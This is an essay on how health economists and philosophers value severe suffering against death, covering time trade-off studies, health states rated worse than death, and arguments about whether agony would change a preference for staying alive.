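Health economists usually give death a value of 0 and full health a value of 1. One of the two main methods for placing other conditions on this scale is the *time trade-off*, in which a person chooses between a period in poor health and a shorter period in full health. Stalmeier and Roudijk (2024), in *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick*, give the example of someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years in a wheelchair. For this person, life in a wheelchair has a value of 0.7.

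In the *standard gamble*, the person chooses between certain poor health and a gamble that gives either full health or immediate death. If they are indifferent when the chance of full health is 90 per cent, the condition has a value of 0.9. The pill experiment was a similar gamble, but with money as the prize.

Neither method tests the life-first preference directly, because an agent can prefer any amount of agony to death and still give up years of life to avoid agony. Suppose that a year of being dead is twice as bad for an agent as a year of agony. The agent is then indifferent between ten years of agony and five healthy years followed by death, because five more years of being dead are as bad as ten years of agony. The agent would also accept a risk of death of up to 50 per cent to avoid the agony, so both methods give agony a value of 0.5.

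The table compares this agent with three others facing the same ten years.

| Agent | Time trade-off value of agony | Standard gamble value of agony |
|---|---|---|
| A year of being dead is twice as bad as a year of agony | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Puts expected length of life first | 1 | 1 |
| Puts surviving the next twelve months first | As low as 0.1 | 1 |
| A year of being dead is half as bad as a year of agony | Below 0 | Below 0 |

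Someone with the life-first preference under certainty values every painful condition above 0. Under risk, the preference requires a standard gamble value of exactly 1 for every condition, however bad. Refusing to give up any time is a sign of putting length of life first, which is only one version of the preference.

### Conditions with negative values

The simplest time trade-off can't measure how much worse than death a condition is, because nobody can live for less than zero years. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* (Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2020) used a version that adds healthy years at the end. A person compares ten years in poor health, followed by ten healthy years, with some number of healthy years and then death. If six healthy years are as good as the whole twenty, the person would give up four healthy years to avoid ten in poor health, so the condition's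 value is −0.4.

Governments use average values like these to compare treatments. The EQ-5D questionnaire describes health by how well people can move around, wash and dress themselves and carry out their usual activities, and by how much pain and anxiety or depression they have. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) estimates values for the questionnaire's current version from interviews with 1,200 adults. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports a value of −0.567 for the worst condition. On this scale, a year in that condition cancels out almost seven months of full health.

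The averages depend heavily on method. The worst condition had a value of −0.594 in an older British set and −0.285 in an English one. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that more than a third of all conditions were rated worse than death in the older set, compared with 5.1 per cent in the English set. The situation people imagine also matters. In *Does context matter*, the share of conditions rated worse than death in the UK rose from 12.2 to 24.6 per cent when researchers asked people to imagine having three months to live and little support.

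A negative average can also hide a minority who would accept the worst condition. Shah and colleagues asked 299 British adults to choose between dying immediately and living for ten years with the worst problems on the questionnaire. Sixty-nine, or 23 per cent, chose the ten years. The interviewers then asked these 69 whether any health problem would make them choose death, and 37 could think of one. The other 32, about 11 per cent of the whole sample, could not.

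Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) got a similar result in *A new method for valuing health*, a smaller study that encouraged people to reflect on their answers and change them. Of 76 people, 18 chose ten years in the worst condition, and 14 of these couldn't think of any problem that would make them choose death instead.

These are probably the closest published counts of people with the life-first preference under certainty. They could be too high, because people who couldn't think of a limit in an interview may still have one, and a preference that holds for ten years might not hold for every finite amount of suffering. They could also be too low, because most of the problems that people described to Shah and colleagues were vegetative states or severe brain damage. Someone who would choose death over a permanent coma might still prefer any amount of *suffering* to death, if they value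 conscious life.

The answers were also unreliable. Shah and colleagues measured the worst condition in three ways, and when thinking of their own health, only 53 per cent of people were consistent about whether it was better or worse than death. Many of the 69 may have found the choice difficult.

### People who give up no time

Much larger groups refuse to shorten their lives in exchange for better health. *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* reports interviews with 414 patients, who on average thought a year in their current health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. Forty-one per cent would give up no time, and another 28 per cent would give up at most a month, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. But 6 per cent would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health.

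The patients were valuing their present health, and few of them can have been in agony. Those who refuse to give up any time alive for better health may want to live as long as possible whatever happens, but someone who won't give up a month to be rid of arthritis might still give up years to be rid of something worse.

In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the general public attribute to different health states?*, 20 per cent of participants would not give up any time alive to avoid the side effects of medication, but only 5 per cent refused to give up any to avoid psychosis. Five people, about 4 per cent, refused in every scenario. Most of the refusals over side effects therefore had more to do with the mildness of the problem than with an absolute priority on life. If an interviewer offers to trade only whole years, someone who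 would give up two weeks to avoid a dry mouth is recorded as giving up nothing.

Even people who say they want a long life will usually give up some of it for better health. *"Married with children" the influence of significant others in TTO exercises* compares 599 people who said they would prefer a shorter life in perfect health with 468 who would prefer a longer one in imperfect health. Those who preferred the longer life still gave up an average of 2.5 years to avoid the mildest of three conditions and 5.2 years to avoid the worst.

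Some people refuse to give up years of life in exchange for full health because they have others to think of. One patient in *Reporting and valuing one's own health*, who had diabetes and poor sight, thought it would be very selfish to choose fewer years in full health while they still had children and grandchildren. This patient might have accepted the trade if nobody had depended on them, so the refusal is not evidence that they value their own survival above all else.

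A refusal to trade can also be a protest against the exercise. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, in which people traded years of life for money, lists this as one possible reason, alongside sincere preference and the design of the questions. Religious objections probably matter, because someone who believes that choosing death is forbidden may refuse even a hypothetical trade. Stalmeier and Roudijk found eight studies in which religion made a significant difference, and religious people gave up less time in seven of them. According to *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, Polish believers in an afterlife were less likely to trade than other Poles, but a Dutch study found no such relationship. The Polish believers who refused can hardly have done so because they thought death was annihilation.

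### How long people think they could bear it

The life-first preference covers suffering of any length, so it matters whether people would accept a terrible condition for a month but not for a decade. Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults about such choices. Almost half preferred a short time in a very bad condition to either immediate death or a long time in that condition. The point at which more time became worse ranged from three months to two years. Many wanted a few final weeks to say goodbye and put their affairs in order.

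Someone who prefers three months of this condition to three years would rather be dead for the remaining time. They could still prefer the whole three years to dying today, because the first weeks might be worth so much to them. But if they chose again after three months, they would choose death. An agent for whom each year of being dead is worse than a year of agony would not choose this way, because that agent always wants more time.

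All 21 people gave up some years of life in at least one choice, so none gave length of life absolute priority. The sample is far too small to show how rare that priority is.

### Greenberg's poll

The essay on endurists and serenists cites a Twitter poll in which Spencer Greenberg asked people to imagine eleven months of terrible, constant pain with a 1 per cent chance of survival. Of those who answered, 40.3 per cent said they would fight until the end, and the essay classes them as endurists. The other 59.7 per cent said they would choose euthanasia.

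That is a mistake, because the poll includes a 1 per cent chance of survival. If survivors could expect fifty more good years, that chance is worth six months of good life on average. Someone might reasonably accept eleven months of pain for it and still prefer death if there were no chance of survival. Others may have chosen to fight because they object to euthanasia, or because fighting sounds admirable.

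The poll is better evidence about the majority. If those respondents answered sincerely, they would rather die than endure less than a year of terrible pain, even with some chance of recovery, so they lack the life-first preference. But Greenberg's followers are not a random sample of people, and they were probably comfortable when they answered.

### Would severe enough pain change anyone's mind?

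The forum critic who thought that any professional torturer could make a person choose death was raising the main objection to people who sincerely hold the life-first preference. We can state it as an argument with three premises:

1. Severe enough suffering would make the holder prefer death.
2. This later preference would be better informed, because the holder would then know what the suffering was like.
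3. When a person's preferences conflict, the better-informed one has authority.

If all three are true, the holder should already accept that death is preferable to suffering that severe.

Nobody could ethically test the first premise on the kind of suffering it describes. Evidence about illness shows that people predict their own reactions poorly, but often because they expect to cope worse than they do. Some of the people Devlin and colleagues interviewed gave locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person can move little except their eyes, as a reason to choose death. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with the syndrome for *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients* (2011), and 47 of the 65 who rated their well-being said they were happy. The unhappiest patients may have been less likely to reply, but the result is still very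 different from what most healthy people would expect.

Other evidence shows that wishes about survival change in both directions. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an illness. The importance they gave to extending life was stable for only 61 per cent, compared with at least 80 per cent for every other preference, such as being comfortable. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that 700 of 5,646 older Americans changed their minds within eight years about whether to limit treatment in a living will.

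Adaptation is a weak defence against the torturer, though. People adapt to a disability partly by finding new things to do and enjoy, and a torturer can prevent that and keep making the pain worse. The first premise is probably true of most people, but it is harder to establish for everyone, since a person's capacity to feel pain may have a limit, and some people may be able to bear all the pain they can feel.

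Extreme pain might also destroy a person's ability to compare the options before it changed their preference. Someone who would agree to anything to stop the pain, including things they would refuse if they understood them, isn't expressing a considered preference for death.

### Whether pain informs or distorts

The second premise is plausible because a person in agony knows something about agony that a comfortable person doesn't. But the comparison is with being dead, which they know no more about than anyone else. Pain also takes over attention. A healthy person who imagines being incontinent may overlook everything else in their life, and a person in agony may do so even more completely.

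A study of childbirth gives some support to the view that pain distorts judgement. *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Jay Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) reports whether women cared more about avoiding pain or avoiding anaesthetics at several stages. A month before the birth, they tended to want to avoid anaesthetics. Their preferences moved towards pain relief during active labour, then moved back by a month after the birth. By then they knew what labour was like, so if pain had changed their minds only by informing them, they should have kept favouring pain relief. However, they may have forgotten how bad the pain was, in which case they understood the choice better during labour.

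Fear of death can also distort judgement. Stalmeier and Roudijk use terror management theory to explain why people are reluctant to give up time alive. The theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their values and their hopes of living on. In one experiment they describe, reminding Dutch people of death raised the number of goals they expected their national team to score against Germany from 1.1 to 1.6. Stalmeier and Roudijk admit that nobody has proved the link to the time trade-off. But if thinking about death can inflate people's expectations in this way, it might also make them overestimate how much suffering they would accept to stay alive, so someone who calmly puts life first isn't necessarily thinking more clearly than someone in pain.

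The third premise does not account for experiences that change what people care about as well as what they know. A heroin addict knows far more about heroin than someone who has never tried it, but that person has no reason to adopt the addict's preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014), with the example of someone deciding whether to become a vampire. All the vampires say it is wonderful, but becoming a vampire may have given them the tastes that make it seem so. Likewise, if everyone under torture came to prefer death, they might have learned something true from the torture, or it might have changed their values.

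The objection should make people who hold the life-first preference much less confident in it, especially if they have never been in severe pain, though it doesn't prove that the preference is irrational. Someone who has had only headaches has almost no evidence for predicting that they would bear *any* agony.

### Holders who expect no change

Another forum discussion mentioned a person who would supposedly burn in a lake of lava forever to go on existing. A reader asked whether people like this expect to prefer the suffering while they endure it, or would condemn themselves to it even though they expect to regret it. The reader thought both groups were horribly mistaken, but in different ways.

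A *steadfast* holder expects to go on preferring life throughout the suffering. If that is right, the person never has conflicting preferences, and the first premise of the torture objection is false.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes several theories of what such a person has reason to do. On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires, so the steadfast holder has reason to stay alive at every stage. A second version counts only the desires a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. This version is harder to apply, because someone in agony has learned a relevant fact but finds it difficult to think clearly.

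On a third version, some desires are irrational in themselves. Parfit's example is a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. The day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. The steadfast holder's preference is not irrational in the same way, because the holder doesn't ignore any pain and has a reason to endure it, which is to stay alive. A critic could still argue that this reason isn't good enough.

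According to the self-interest theory, which Parfit opposes, people should do what would make their whole lives go best. The theory may support living on in agony if welfare means getting what one wants, but not if it means only pleasure and the absence of pain.

Someone who believes they would choose life under any finite suffering has no need to restrict their later choices. If they are right about themselves, they will choose life anyway, and if they are wrong, the restriction would force them to endure something they no longer want.

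### Holders who bind themselves

A *self-binder* expects to wish for death during the suffering, and arranges in advance for others to ignore that wish. The familiar example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. He was right, because he wanted to survive both before and after the song, and his desire to be released was brief. A temporary wish to die is similar, and people who have lived through one are often glad that somebody kept them safe.

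The comparison fails if the suffering lasts until the person who bound himself in advance dies. He still wants to die at the end, and he never becomes glad that the others ignored that wish.

On the simplest present-aim theory, the self-binder has reason to bind himself now and will have reason to undo it later. Parfit doesn't regard this as a contradiction, because he thinks people's reasons can depend on when they act. But the theory doesn't settle whether the friend or doctor who must carry out the arrangement should follow the self-binder's earlier wish or his later one.

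Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose that living on is better than dying by 10 units for the self-binder's present self and worse by 30 units for his future self. Binding himself is then justified only if his present self gets more than three quarters of the weight. But if his present self considers death infinitely worse than suffering, and his future self's preference for death is finite, any positive weight on his present self justifies binding, even if his future self would be in agony for a thousand years. This seems unfair to the future self, and it is a reason not to let one self decide the matter merely because its utilities are infinite.

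Parfit's own example of self-binding is a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

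A self-binder can't say the same without defeating his own purpose. If suffering changed him so much that the person begging for death was no longer him, he would not have survived, and he would have condemned someone else to torture. Parfit suggests that people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, and hardly anyone thinks it permissible to make another person suffer without limit because one wants them to stay alive.

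If the person in agony is still the self-binder, he does get the survival he wanted. But he also has as much claim to decide about his own life when he begs for death as he had when he made the arrangement, and he is now in pain.
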